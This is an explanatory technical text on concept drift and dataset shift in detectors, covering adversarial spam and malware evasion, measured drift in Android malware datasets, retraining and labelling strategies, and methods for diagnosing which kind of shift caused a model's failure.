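Some drift comes from changes in technology. Webb and colleagues describe how chips in credit cards changed the kinds of fraud criminals could commit. As more customers received the new cards, the new kinds of fraud became more common.

Changes in writing tools have a similar effect on language. Columbia Engineering reports that AI generated an estimated 51% of spam in April 2025. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), these messages are more formal than those people write and contain fewer grammatical errors. The researchers found that attackers mainly used AI to improve their wording, without changing their strategy. Better wording can still make errors less useful for identifying spam. If 30% of spam and 5% of legitimate messages contain obvious errors, the likelihood ratio for an error is 6. If better tools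 cut the figure for spam to 10%, the ratio falls to 2.

A class can also gain a new kind of member. Kaspersky reports that when Singapore gave its citizens vouchers for the country's 60th anniversary in 2025, fraudsters quickly built copies of the official website. Phishing pages collected before then could not have included these copies. Webb and colleagues call such a change "subconcept drift" when it affects only part of the input space. A new form of fraud changes the probability of fraud for the transactions it involves, while older forms may continue as before. Average accuracy can then stay high while the detector misses almost every case of the new form.

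Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022), in *Learn to Adapt*, distinguish a wholly new class of malware from a variant of a known one. Whether a new family counts as a new class depends on the program's labels. It is a class absent from training if the program names malware families. If the program only separates malicious from benign, the new family is a new part of the malicious class, so p(x|y) changes.

### Attackers who respond to the detector

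Fawcett points out that spammers have an interest in making spam indistinguishable from legitimate email. Simple filters could block early spam by its predictable subject lines. When filters began to scan message bodies for words such as "viagra", spammers inserted punctuation into the words or hid meaningless code between the letters. Some filters then removed these additions and counted them as further evidence of spam. Spammers also padded their messages with common English words to mislead filters that weigh every word.

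*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) lists three properties that distinguish adversarial drift. It affects only the malicious class, depends on the classifier in use, and is aimed at making that classifier fail. The paper describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the classifier's design. The attacker submits varied samples, notes which ones the classifier accepts as legitimate, and then combines and slightly alters those to produce many more.

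When attackers adapt to detectors, past drift is a poor guide to future drift. Earlier records reflect attackers' responses to earlier detectors, and a new detector gives them something different to avoid. Suppose a feature of malware has kept the same frequency for five years because no widely used detector relied on it. Accurate data from those years would lead a developer looking for stable features to choose it, but attackers would then have a reason to remove it.

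Attackers can also target a detector's retraining. In an example from Kuppa and Le-Khac, an intruder at an industrial plant alters sensor readings so slowly that neither the intrusion detector nor the drift monitor raises an alarm. The system records the false readings as normal and trains on them at the next update.

In the worst case, attackers imitate benign items perfectly. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for every input the detector can receive, and the detector's best estimate of p(malicious|x) is the overall share of malicious items. Sethi and Kantardzic note that retraining on the same features cannot help, because those features no longer separate the classes. They argue that a defender should sometimes accept a detector that is slightly easier to evade if this makes attacks easier to notice and recover from.

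Attackers cannot change everything, however. Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* that altered traffic must still achieve the attack's purpose. A program that scans a network has to contact many machines, whatever its packets look like. Features tied to the attack's purpose should be harder to disguise than a word or a packet size, though an attacker may still be able to scan more slowly or from several machines.

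### When benign items change

Legitimate software and traffic also change. Michel and colleagues describe network drift as affecting attacks and the background traffic at the same time, which is broader than Sethi and Kantardzic's definition. *DRMD* notes that developers add functions to benign Android apps. Operating system updates also change the calls those apps make.

Drift in the benign class causes more false alarms if benign items acquire features that the detector associates with malware. If the detector flags 8.2% of benign items instead of 5%, false alarms per 10,000 items increase from 450 to about 740, and the share of alarms that are correct falls from 0.667 to 0.55. This increase of about three percentage points in the false-alarm rate lowers the share of correct alarms as much as the 35-point fall in recall did. The detector still finds 90% of the malware, but analysts have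 more alarms to check.

By Bayes' rule, a change in either benign or malicious apps can change p(y|x), the probability that an app with given features is malicious. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) therefore draws too clean a division when it associates changes in benign apps with virtual drift, which leaves p(y|x) the same, and changes in malware with real drift. Suppose that 60% of malicious apps and 5% of benign ones record sound, and that 10% of apps are malicious. An app that records sound is then malicious with probability 57%. If voice features become popular and 20% of benign apps record sound, that probability falls to 25%, although malware has not changed.

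Alam and colleagues also argue that drift affects malware more severely than benign apps. Their evidence is that two kinds of model, tested on two Android datasets, were less confident on average about malware. This is plausible because attackers have a reason to change their malware, but confidence is an indirect measure of drift. It may also be lower for malware because the training data contained fewer malicious examples.

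### A disease whose symptoms changed

The typical symptoms of COVID-19 also changed while its name and definition stayed the same, although there was no detector to evade. In a North Carolina study, *COVID-19 Symptoms by Variant Period*, 55% of people with symptoms reported a loss of taste or smell before the Delta variant arrived, compared with 17% during the Omicron period. Sore throat became more common, rising from 54% to 71%.

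Suppose that 10% of the people who seek a test are infected and that 2% of uninfected people report a loss of taste or smell. At the earlier rate of 55% among infected people, a person with this symptom has a 75% chance of having COVID-19. At 17%, the chance is 49%, and a screening rule based on the symptom would find fewer than a third as many cases.

Vaccination was spreading at the same time, so the variant may not be the only cause. During the Delta period, vaccinated people in North Carolina had lower odds of every symptom except fatigue and sore throat. But the overall pattern was similar in separate analyses of vaccinated and unvaccinated people. A British study, *Symptom prevalence, duration, and risk of hospital admission*, matched 4,990 people infected in the Delta period with 4,990 from the Omicron period by age, sex and number of vaccine doses. Loss of smell was still less common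 with Omicron, so although vaccination evidently affected symptoms, it does not account for this change.

Some symptoms were poor evidence of infection with either variant. In English contact-tracing data, *Comparative symptomatology of infection with SARS-CoV-2 variants Omicron (B.1.1.529) and Delta (B.1.617.2)* found that only about 30% of people with Omicron reported a fever, so checking temperatures would miss most cases. Fever was even less common with Delta when the researchers examined each symptom individually, so this is not an example of drift.

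The pandemic also changed how words were used. If a program was trained in 2019 to sort news articles by subject, "lockdown" would have appeared in its training data mainly in reports about prisons and schools. In 2020 the word became common in health reporting, then in articles about sport and business. Its frequency changed in nearly every class, which changed how strongly it indicated each one.

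### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift also differs in its timing. *CaDrift* (2026) distinguishes four patterns:

- In sudden drift, a new distribution replaces the old one in a single step.
- In gradual drift, the two coexist for a time before the new one takes over.
- In incremental drift, the distribution changes slightly at every step.
- In recurring drift, an old distribution returns.

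Writers use these terms differently. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) treats "gradual" and "incremental" as synonyms. Webb and colleagues use "probabilistic drift" for drift in which two distributions coexist, and "gradual" for any change in small steps.

Gradual drift has a simple formula. If f is the share of the new distribution, which rises from 0 to 1, then

p_t(x|y) = (1 − f) p_old(x|y) + f p_new(x|y).

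In the malware example, suppose family B gains ten percentage points of the malware each month at A's expense. This lowers recall by 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.45) = 0.05 a month, so recall takes seven months to fall from 0.90 to 0.55. If the programs in family A instead changed a little every month (incremental drift), recall could fall at the same rate. The developers could not tell from a graph of total recall whether to reweight their old examples or replace them.

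The mix can also change quickly. In the British symptom study, Delta still caused more than 70% of infections on 27 November 2021, and Omicron caused more than 70% by 20 December. The whole transition could have happened between updates of a diagnostic model updated every three months.

Some changes last only a short time. Fawcett recounts that in April 2003 spammers flooded inboxes with advertisements for playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men. The campaign soon faded, and few of its distinctive terms remained useful for recognising spam. Webb and colleagues warn that a system can lose accuracy if it adapts to such a brief change and does not restore the old model afterwards. However, a brief campaign may look the same as a lasting change when it starts.

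Recurring drift is easier to prepare for if it follows a calendar. In the spam archive from 2002, the word "christmas" surged late in the year, and Fawcett presumed it would do so every year. Developers can keep old examples for the next occurrence, or train a separate model for each recurring pattern, as Kuppa and Le-Khac mention. A filter trained only on the last three months of email will have no Christmas spam in its training data when the next season begins.

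## Measured drift in malware, phishing and intrusion detection

To measure drift, researchers must train a detector on older examples and test it on newer ones. Many malware researchers instead pooled several years of data and split it at random, and their F1 scores for Android malware reached 0.99. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examined how much of this success came from the testing method.

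### Training on the future

A random split puts future apps in the training data. Suppose a malware family with 100 variants first appears in June 2016. In ten-fold cross-validation, a common procedure, researchers divide the data into ten parts and test on each part after training on the other nine. Each time, they train the detector on about 90 of the variants and test it on the rest. In real use, a detector trained in 2014 would have to classify all 100 without having trained on any.

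Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three constraints for a realistic test:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- In each test period, the malicious and benign apps must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can score well by recognising an app's age.
- The share of malware in the test data must match the share in actual use. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and the team settled on 10%.

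They applied these constraints to 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, labelled by how many antivirus engines flagged each one. The table gives the F1 scores of Drebin and MaMaDroid for different ways of splitting the data, with the same share of malware in training and testing.

| Split | Drebin, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | Drebin, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
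| Random | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Test of detecting older apps | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Benign and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

With 10% malware, testing in time order lowered Drebin's score by more than a third and MaMaDroid's by about three-fifths. With 90% malware, the order had little effect on the scores. At that proportion, a program that flagged every app would have a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 0.947, so the scores in the last two columns are weak evidence of whether a detector still works. MaMaDroid's published score of 0.99 came from a test with 86% malware.

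In another experiment, the team removed benign apps from the test data and kept all the malware. Recall stayed the same while precision rose, as expected from prior shift alone.

The constraints also changed which detector looked best. MaMaDroid had the best published scores, but a neural network that used Drebin's features performed best over the two test years.

### A score for performance over time

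To compare detectors that decline at different rates, Pendlebury and colleagues defined the area under time, or AUT:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N−1) × Σ [f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1})] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N−1.

Here f(x_k) is a score such as F1, calculated only on the apps from test month k, and N is the number of months. A detector that scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three successive months has an AUT of (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. A detector that scores 0.6 every month has the same AUT, so the AUT can hide a steep decline.

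Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) therefore also calculated the AUT over shorter periods in *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the study. They used 259,230 apps and extended the test to the end of 2018. Drebin scored 0.85 and the neural network 0.84 in a random split, but their AUTs over the 48 test months were 0.50 and 0.49. The neural network had lost its earlier lead of 0.64 to 0.58.

Drebin's AUT was 0.72 in the first test year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. The quarterly score fell to 0.31 in early 2017, recovered to 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018 and then dropped to 0.14. The researchers kept the share of malware between 8% and 12% every month, so a falling share cannot explain the declines.

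These scores are for Android detectors from 2017 or earlier that were trained on apps from 2014 and never updated, so they don't show how accurate current products are. Kan and colleagues also ran case studies on Windows programs and PDF files, and found drift less pronounced there.

### Twelve years of Android apps

Longer datasets followed. *LAMDA* covers 1,008,381 apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, for which the source archive had no valid entries. Its developers trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, kept back the last month of each year as a first test, and then tested on later years without retraining. These are the results for LightGBM, which did best in the first test:

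| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The detector flagged fewer benign apps than at the start, so almost all of the decline came from missed malware. The averages don't show how much scores varied between years. Scores dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, were higher from 2019 to 2022, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. The miss rate for 2016–2017 has a standard deviation of 31 points. If most of that spread comes from the difference between the two years, the detector missed about 20% of malware in 2016 and 80% in 2017.

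The size of the decline depends on the dataset. On APIGraph, LightGBM trained on 2012 apps missed 22% of malware in 2013, 48% in 2014 and an average of 45% from 2015 to 2018. APIGraph's original labelling threshold of 15 scanners made another detector's decline look smaller than it was, and may have done the same for LightGBM's.

Kamol and colleagues found a similar pattern in McNdroid, which draws on the same archive and also runs to 2025. They trained only on apps from 2013. LightGBM's F1 score with string features had already fallen from 91.6 to 40.3 on apps from 2016 and 2017.

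### Families that vanish and return

The sharp drop in 2017 coincides with a change in the most common malware families. The table gives the number of apps from four large families in McNdroid.

| Family | 2013 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dowgin | 6,839 | 2,259 | 32 | 17 | 980 |
| kuguo | 5,295 | 4,025 | 3 | 8 | 679 |
| dnotua | 2 | 35 | 3,547 | 5,053 | 451 |
| smsreg | 1,041 | 1,089 | 67 | 142 | 5,069 |
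| All malware | 38,324 | 30,683 | 19,781 | 34,254 | 46,553 |

The dowgin and kuguo families made up 32% of the malware in 2013 and 0.2% in 2017. Dnotua, almost absent from the training year, made up 18% in 2017. In 2019 dnotua declined and the other three families returned in larger numbers, which may help explain why detectors trained on old apps did better again. This resembles the calculation in which family B spreads while the programs in each family stay the same.

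The features of some families also changed over time. *LAMDA* found only ten families that appeared in every year through 2024. Six of them, including airpush and smsreg, had fairly stable features, whereas umpay, fakeapp and dnotua changed markedly around 2017 and 2018. Old examples of smsreg should therefore remain useful for longer than old examples of umpay.

Family names are an imperfect guide, however. In *LAMDA*, the share of malware apps that the naming tool could not group with any others rose from 3% in 2013 to 84% in 2021. Malware may have become more varied, but antivirus companies may also have given their detections less specific names.

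### Benign apps changed more but did less harm

Kamol and colleagues compared the features of each year's Android apps with those of apps from 2013, separately for malicious and benign apps. Benign apps had changed more than malicious ones. The largest change was in the graph of which functions call which, probably because Android's functions and programmers' habits had changed.

This does not necessarily contradict Alam and colleagues, who argue that drift affects malware more severely, because how far a class moves does not determine how much detection suffers. Benign apps can change a great deal without acquiring the features that a detector associates with malware, and the low false-alarm rates in *LAMDA* suggest that this happened. Malware can escape detection by losing a few familiar features while most of the program stays the same.

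The types of feature also aged differently. Kamol and colleagues trained three detectors, one on strings, one on call graphs and one on behaviour in a test environment, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa fell from 0.77 in 2014 to below zero in 2024. In 2024 and 2025, the behaviour-based detector disagreed with the other two on about 30% of apps. Nearly all the apps from those years are benign, so most of these disagreements are about benign software. The imbalance also lowers kappa, because detectors that label almost everything benign would often agree by chance.

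### Other explanations for the falling scores

Part of the decline in F1 comes from malware's shrinking share of the data. *LAMDA* has only 794 malicious apps from 2024 and 23 from 2025, though its target was 50,000 a year. If LightGBM had kept its original error rates, missing 1.74% of malware and flagging 2.69% of benign apps, this change alone would have lowered its F1 score to about 55 on the 2024 apps and below 4 on the 2025 apps. McNdroid has the same problem, since its malware share falls from 40% in 2013 to 1.3% in 2025.

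Miss rates are better evidence of class-conditional drift because they are calculated from malicious apps alone. But the 2018–2025 average gives the 2025 rate, based on 23 apps, the same weight as the 2020 rate, based on 46,355. The results for 2016 and 2017 are more reliable, as are those Kan and colleagues obtained with a fixed malware share.

Wrong labels could also raise the miss rate, and the labels for 2017 are unusually doubtful. When *LAMDA* compared its labels with newer scan reports, 5.2% of the 2017 malware now counted as benign, compared with 0.05% for 2013. Nearly half of the 2017 malware had fewer flags than before. But if the detector missed half the malware, including all the reclassified apps, removing those apps would lower the miss rate by only about three percentage points.

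A separate experiment also suggests that doubtful labels were not the main cause of the decline. The developers built versions of the dataset in which all malware had exactly the same number of antivirus flags. With four flags, LightGBM's F1 score fell from 0.85 in the first test to 0.24 in 2016–2017 and 0.13 in later years. With ten flags, it fell from 0.86 to 0.20 and 0.16. If doubtful labels had caused most of the decline, the score should have fallen much less for malware that ten scanners recognised.

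It is harder to rule out effects from how the apps were collected. Old malware keeps entering the archive, so the return of dowgin and kuguo in 2019 may partly reflect late submissions. The few malicious apps from 2024 and 2025 are those that at least four scanners had already flagged, and they may differ from malware that scanners take longer to recognise. Both datasets also exclude apps that the analysis tools could not process. Deliberately obscured code often causes such failures, so the tests probably omit some of the malware that had changed most.

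None of this makes it likely that the rise in missed malware from 2% to half is an artefact. Malware did come to look different, but it is uncertain how much of the change in any one year came from the malware in circulation and how much from the archive.

### Normal behaviour that shifts

Some intrusion detectors learn only what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm for anything else. The main danger for these detectors is a change in normal activity. *CAShift* (2025) studies this problem in logs from cloud systems.

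In an invented example, a detector flags 1% of normal sessions and 90% of attacks. Out of 10,000 sessions, 100 are attacks, so it raises 90 correct alarms and 99 false ones. A software update then adds an unfamiliar message to 10% of normal sessions, and the detector flags every session that contains it. The attacks have not changed and the detector still finds 90 of them, but false alarms rise to about 1,080, so the share of alarms that are correct falls from 48% to 8%.

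The developers can repair this detector without new examples of attacks, but they need logs of normal activity recorded after the update and some assurance that no attacker was active at the time.

### Retraining and the cost of labels

The simplest response to drift is to retrain, but the results depend on which data is used. Kamol and colleagues updated detectors year by year and measured their average F1 score over all years in the dataset. After the 2025 update, a detector based on strings scored 31.8 when each update used only the newest year's apps, 74.6 when it also used a sample of older ones, and 91.4 when the team retrained it on everything. The dataset had only 612 malicious apps from 2025, and training on that year alone evidently overwrote much of what the detector had learned about malware. The average includes years that were already in the training data, so the 91.4 does not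 predict performance on new apps.

Retraining on all new samples requires labelling them all. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that more than 300,000 new malicious Android samples appear each month and that an analyst can review about 80 samples a day. At that rate, one analyst would need about 3,750 working days to label a month's samples. Waiting for antivirus companies to agree on labels, as with the 90-day delay used for *EMBER2024*, takes less work but is slower.

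Active learning reduces the work by choosing a few informative samples for people to label. A method by Chen, Ding and Wagner selects apps the detector is uncertain about each month and then updates the detector. Kamol and colleagues tested this method with several monthly budgets, using strings as features. The second column assumes 80 samples a day.

| Labels a month | Analyst days a month | F1, 2016–2017 | F1, 2018–2025 |
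|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 | 77.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 82.6 | 67.2 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 86.2 | 70.1 |
| 400 | 5 | 87.0 | 70.5 |

Even 50 labels a month helped greatly, since LightGBM without updates scored 40.3 and 35.7 in the same periods. Doubling the monthly budget from 200 to 400 labels added less than a point. A likely reason is that if a detector confidently classifies a new malware family as benign, selecting samples by uncertainty will not send that family to an analyst.

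Another method, CADE, instead looks for samples unlike anything in the training data. With 400 labels a month, it scored 52.2 in 2016–2017 and 20.6 in later years. Perhaps it used many of its labels on benign apps, which had changed most. Its developers could not have foreseen this from a shorter test, since CADE's F1 score was 0.89 on APIGraph, which covers seven years, but 0.44 on LAMDA.

Changing the proportions of the existing training data requires no new labels, but it helps little. Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware in Drebin's training data from 10% to 55% by removing benign apps. Over four years, the detector missed 2,842 fewer malicious apps but raised 8,852 more false alarms, and its AUT rose only from 0.50 to 0.51.

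### Letting a detector label its own data

Pseudo-labelling updates a detector without new human labels. The detector classifies new apps, and its developers add its confident answers to the training data as if they were correct. This can work when a class changes slowly. If the detector still classifies most of this month's malware correctly, it can learn new features from those apps that help it recognise malware after the next small change.

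A detector that retrains on its own predictions can reinforce its mistakes, which Alam and colleagues call self-poisoning. Suppose a new malware family has 100 apps, and the detector confidently classifies 70 of them as benign. Retraining on those labels teaches it that the family is benign, and next month it may misclassify all 100. DroidEvolver, an early detector of this kind, had sudden collapses in performance when later researchers tested it with a realistic share of malware.

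Alam and colleagues designed ADAPT to limit this risk. Each month it selects pseudo-labels using separate confidence thresholds for malicious and benign apps, because detectors tend to be less confident about malware. It also trains on blends of existing examples, which makes a model's confidence match its accuracy more closely. Across two Android datasets, two Windows datasets and one of PDF files, ADAPT outperformed competing methods that learn from unlabelled data. Its theoretical justification assumes gradual change, but the family counts for 2017 suggest that malware sometimes changes abruptly.

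CITADEL combines pseudo-labels with active learning. It represents an app as a list of 1s and 0s and makes two altered copies, flipping about 1% of the entries in one and about 5% in the other. If the detector labels the first copy with at least 95% confidence, it trains on the second copy with that label. The reasoning is that a new variant often combines familiar features with unfamiliar ones. When the heavier alteration removes a familiar feature, the detector has to rely on an unfamiliar one to reach the same answer. The method cannot help with a family that has no familiar features.

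With labels for 40% of the samples, CITADEL had an F1 score of 93.5 on the seven-year APIGraph dataset, and the method by Chen and colleagues scored 92.4. On the 12-year *LAMDA* dataset, CITADEL scored 77.7 and the other method scored 43. But CITADEL reached only 44.9 on another 12-year dataset, which used MaMaDroid's grouped features, so grouping features did not guarantee that a detector would stay accurate over that span. Labeling 40% of 300,000 samples a month would also mean 120,000 labels, or 1,500 days of an analyst's time.

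### Declining to classify

A detector can also pass unfamiliar items to a person. Transcendent does this by checking how well a new app fits the examples of the class the detector assigned to it. *DRMD* uses reinforcement learning to train a single system that classifies apps and decides which ones to hand over for labelling.

A detector's recall can appear to rise when it declines to classify some apps, even if it is no better at recognising malware. For example, a detector that finds 550 of the 1,000 malicious apps in a set of 10,000 has a recall of 55%. If it then declines to classify 800 apps, including 300 malicious ones it would have missed, it finds 550 of the remaining 700 malicious apps, and its recall appears to be 79%. The real gain comes from the analysts who review the declined apps, and who may identify the 300 malicious ones after ten days of work. The other 150 malicious apps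 that the detector missed still get through.

ADAPT, CITADEL and *DRMD* use human effort differently. ADAPT can run without new labels after its first training, CITADEL learns from a mixture of human and automatic labels, and *DRMD* requests labels when it abstains from classifying a sample. Their headline scores can't be used to rank them because they did not receive the same number of labels. A fair comparison would give each system the same number of analyst hours and count all the malware that still got through.

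### More attacks of a familiar kind

In late 2026, CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel.

If the attacks look the same as before but are more common, p(y) has changed and p(x|y) has not. This is an inference, because the agency was describing attacks rather than the inputs of any particular detector, and a rise in the number of attacks does not mean they make up a larger share of all activity. Persistent attackers may also change a detector's inputs. For example, a feature that counts login attempts would have higher values if attackers kept trying for longer.

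Suppose phishing rises from 1% to 3% of all messages with no change in wording, and a filter still catches 90% of it and flags 5% of legitimate messages. Out of 10,000 messages, the filter now misses 30 phishing messages instead of 10, while the share of its alarms that are correct rises from 15% to 36%. Retraining it on new phishing messages would help little, because they look like the old ones. A company using the filter would need enough staff to handle 755 alarms instead of 585, and it might lower the alarm threshold because a suspicious message is now more likely to be phishing.

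## Finding out which source caused a failure

Suppose a hospital replaces a scanner and its diagnostic model starts making more mistakes. Engineers might blame image processing, a change of setting because the equipment is new, or change over time because patients with a given disease now produce different images from last year's. All three explanations could be right, so the four sources of shift are not mutually exclusive. They are still useful as a list of things to test, because the tests differ and lead to different repairs.

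### A rival scheme from medical imaging

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) propose a different classification. They add an unobserved variable z, the patient's true anatomy, and treat the image x as an imperfect measurement of it. They also ask whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. To decide, they ask whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Editing a brain scan could change the outline a radiologist draws around a tumour, so the image causes that label. A biopsy result would stay the same if someone edited a photograph of the mole, so in that task the disease causes the image.

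| Shift | What changes | Example | Sources that can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | The patients' anatomy, where the image causes the label | Older patients | New setting, biased collection |
| Prevalence | The frequency of a disease, where the disease causes the image | More patients with cancer | New setting, biased collection |
| Acquisition | How anatomy becomes an image | A scanner with lower resolution | Different processing, new setting |
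| Annotation | The label that people give to the same image | Trainees replace senior radiologists | Labelling decisions |
| Manifestation | How a disease shows in the anatomy | The same disease damages different tissue | Change over time, new setting |

Including the variable z makes it possible to distinguish a change in patients' bodies from a change in how their images are acquired. Without z, both can appear as class-conditional drift, because images of the disease look different in either case. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) likewise describes acquisition shift as a change in f, where x = f(z). Storkey uses the same formula for data that has been processed differently.

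Castro and colleagues also separate the selection of cases from changes in labelling, whereas the four-source classification groups both under collection and labelling. Separating them is better here because reweighting can correct some kinds of selection but cannot correct a label whose meaning has changed.

Acquisition shift covers both a new scanner and a new version of the software that resizes its images, but the two need different investigations. An engineer can run last year's images through the new software but cannot rescan last year's patients on the new scanner. Similarly, a disease may look different because the hospital is in another country or because a new variant has spread. If the cause is a new variant, the old data may also be out of date at the hospital that collected them.

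A single type of shift can have several sources. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) attributes covariate shift to hardware or software faults, environmental changes such as heavier fog, and biased sampling. One software fault it lists is a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit. As the fever example showed, this mistake also changes p(y|x), so it is not strictly covariate shift.

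### Two explanations for fewer alarms

The detector in the alarm example flagged 90% of malicious items and 5% of benign ones, and its alarms fell from 13.5% of all items to 5.85%. The earlier calculation assumed that malicious items had become rarer. Alarms could also fall by the same amount if malicious items were as common as before but harder to detect.

| Situation | Malicious share | Recall | Alarms per 10,000 items | Correct alarms | Missed malicious items |
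|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 0.90 | 1,350 | 900 | 100 |
| Malicious items become rarer | 1% | 0.90 | 585 | 90 | 10 |
| Malicious items become harder to detect | 10% | 0.135 | 585 | 135 | 865 |

Studying the inputs in more detail may not help. Suppose attackers disguise 90% of their malware so well that its features have the same distribution as those of benign items. The detector flags 90% of the undisguised malware and 5% of the disguised malware, for a recall of 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135. The distribution of all inputs is then

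0.1 × [0.1 p(x|malicious) + 0.9 p(x|benign)] + 0.9 p(x|benign) = 0.01 p(x|malicious) + 0.99 p(x|benign),

where p(x|malicious) describes malware before the disguise. The right-hand side is also what the inputs would look like if malware had fallen to 1% and nothing else had changed. The two situations call for opposite responses, but no test that uses only the inputs can tell them apart, however much data it has. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, accordingly describes measuring a deployed model's performance without labels as challenging and often impossible.

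Labeling a small number of items can show whether malware has become rarer or harder to detect. Among items that set off no alarm, 0.1% are malicious if malware has become rarer, and 9.2% are if it has become harder to detect. If an analyst checked 100 of these items at random, they would probably find no malware in the first case and about nine malicious items in the second. Checking only the alarms would reveal less, as with the two malware families. The analyst also needs evidence that the detector lacks, such as what a file does when it runs, because the disguised malware looks benign in the recorded features.

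### The label-shift estimator

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed a method for estimating new class frequencies without new labels. It assumes label shift, so p(x|y) must be the same as in training. Each class then produces each of the model's answers ŷ at the same rate as before. With p for training and q for deployment,

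q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ,y) w(y), where w(y) = q(y)/p(y).

Developers measure p(ŷ,y) on labelled data that they held back from training and q(ŷ) on unlabelled deployment data, and then solve for the weights w(y). For a detector with two classes, the solution reduces to

malicious share = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate) = (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01.

The weights are 0.1 for malicious items and 1.1 for benign ones, and the developers can retrain the detector with them.

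The training data must also contain every class that occurs in deployment, and the model's outputs must differ between classes. The model need not be accurate, but a weak one magnifies sampling error. If recall were 60% and the false-alarm rate 50%, an error of one percentage point in the alarm rate would move the estimate by ten points, compared with 1.2 points for the detector here.

If malware has in fact become harder to detect, the estimator still gives 1%. Retraining with weights of 0.1 and 1.1 would then make the detector less likely to raise an alarm, even though it already misses 86.5% of malware.

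Some violations of the label shift assumption can be detected from the estimates themselves. For example, an alarm rate of 4% would imply a negative share of malicious items. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero because sampling error can produce them for rare classes, but a clearly negative estimate from a large sample is evidence that p(x|y) has changed. They also suggest a more thorough check, which is to weight the labelled training inputs by w(y) and compare them with the deployment inputs across many features. A difference larger than sampling error is evidence against label shift, although a match does not prove label shift, as the disguised malware shows.

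### What unlabelled inputs can rule out

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) turns a similar check into a procedure for chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. The procedure first looks for a difference between new images and a reference set. If it finds one, it estimates the new frequency of each class from the model's answers and resamples the reference set to match. If the difference in image features then disappears, the procedure reports prevalence shift. If the difference remains, it reports covariate shift and uses the model's outputs to decide whether prevalence has also changed.

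With 1,000 new images, the procedure correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts on average. With 500 images, or 250 examinations for mammograms, it identified 89% of scanner changes. In one test on mammograms, monitoring only the model's outputs detected 25% of scanner changes, while comparing image features usually detected at least 80%.

These figures come from shifts that the researchers created by resampling, and the procedure could classify them only as prevalence shift, covariate shift or a mixture of the two. It has no category for a disease whose appearance has changed. Roschewitz and colleagues also acknowledge that it cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population.

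A wrong guess about the source can also lead to a wrong estimate of how well the model is working. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which users will leave a music streaming service. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It can also fall because a database join fails, and the software enters zero for users it cannot match to their listening records. Those users are as active as before, and their risk of leaving has not changed.

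The study compared two ways of estimating the model's F1 score without new labels. One, importance weighting, assumes that the population has changed. The other uses optimal transport to pair new records with old ones and assumes that only the recorded features have changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate and the error from assuming the score stayed the same.

| What happened | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
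|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed for half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true but did worse than no correction when that assumption was false. When both changes happened together, neither method did better than assuming that nothing had changed.

### Dividing an increase in error into three parts

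Once developers have some labelled deployment data, they can measure how much each type of shift contributes to the loss. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the increase in error into the parts caused by familiar but harder-than-average cases becoming more common, by a change in p(y|x), and by cases that were rare or absent in training.

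The difficulty is that p(y|x) can be compared only for inputs that occur in both datasets. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution,

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both training and deployment. The calculation then has three steps:

- Keep the old error rates and move from the training mix of inputs to the shared mix. The change in average error is the part due to harder familiar cases.
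- Keep the shared mix and replace the old error rates with the new ones. This gives the part due to a changed p(y|x).
- Keep the new error rates and move from the shared mix to the deployment mix. This gives the part due to cases that were rare or absent in training.

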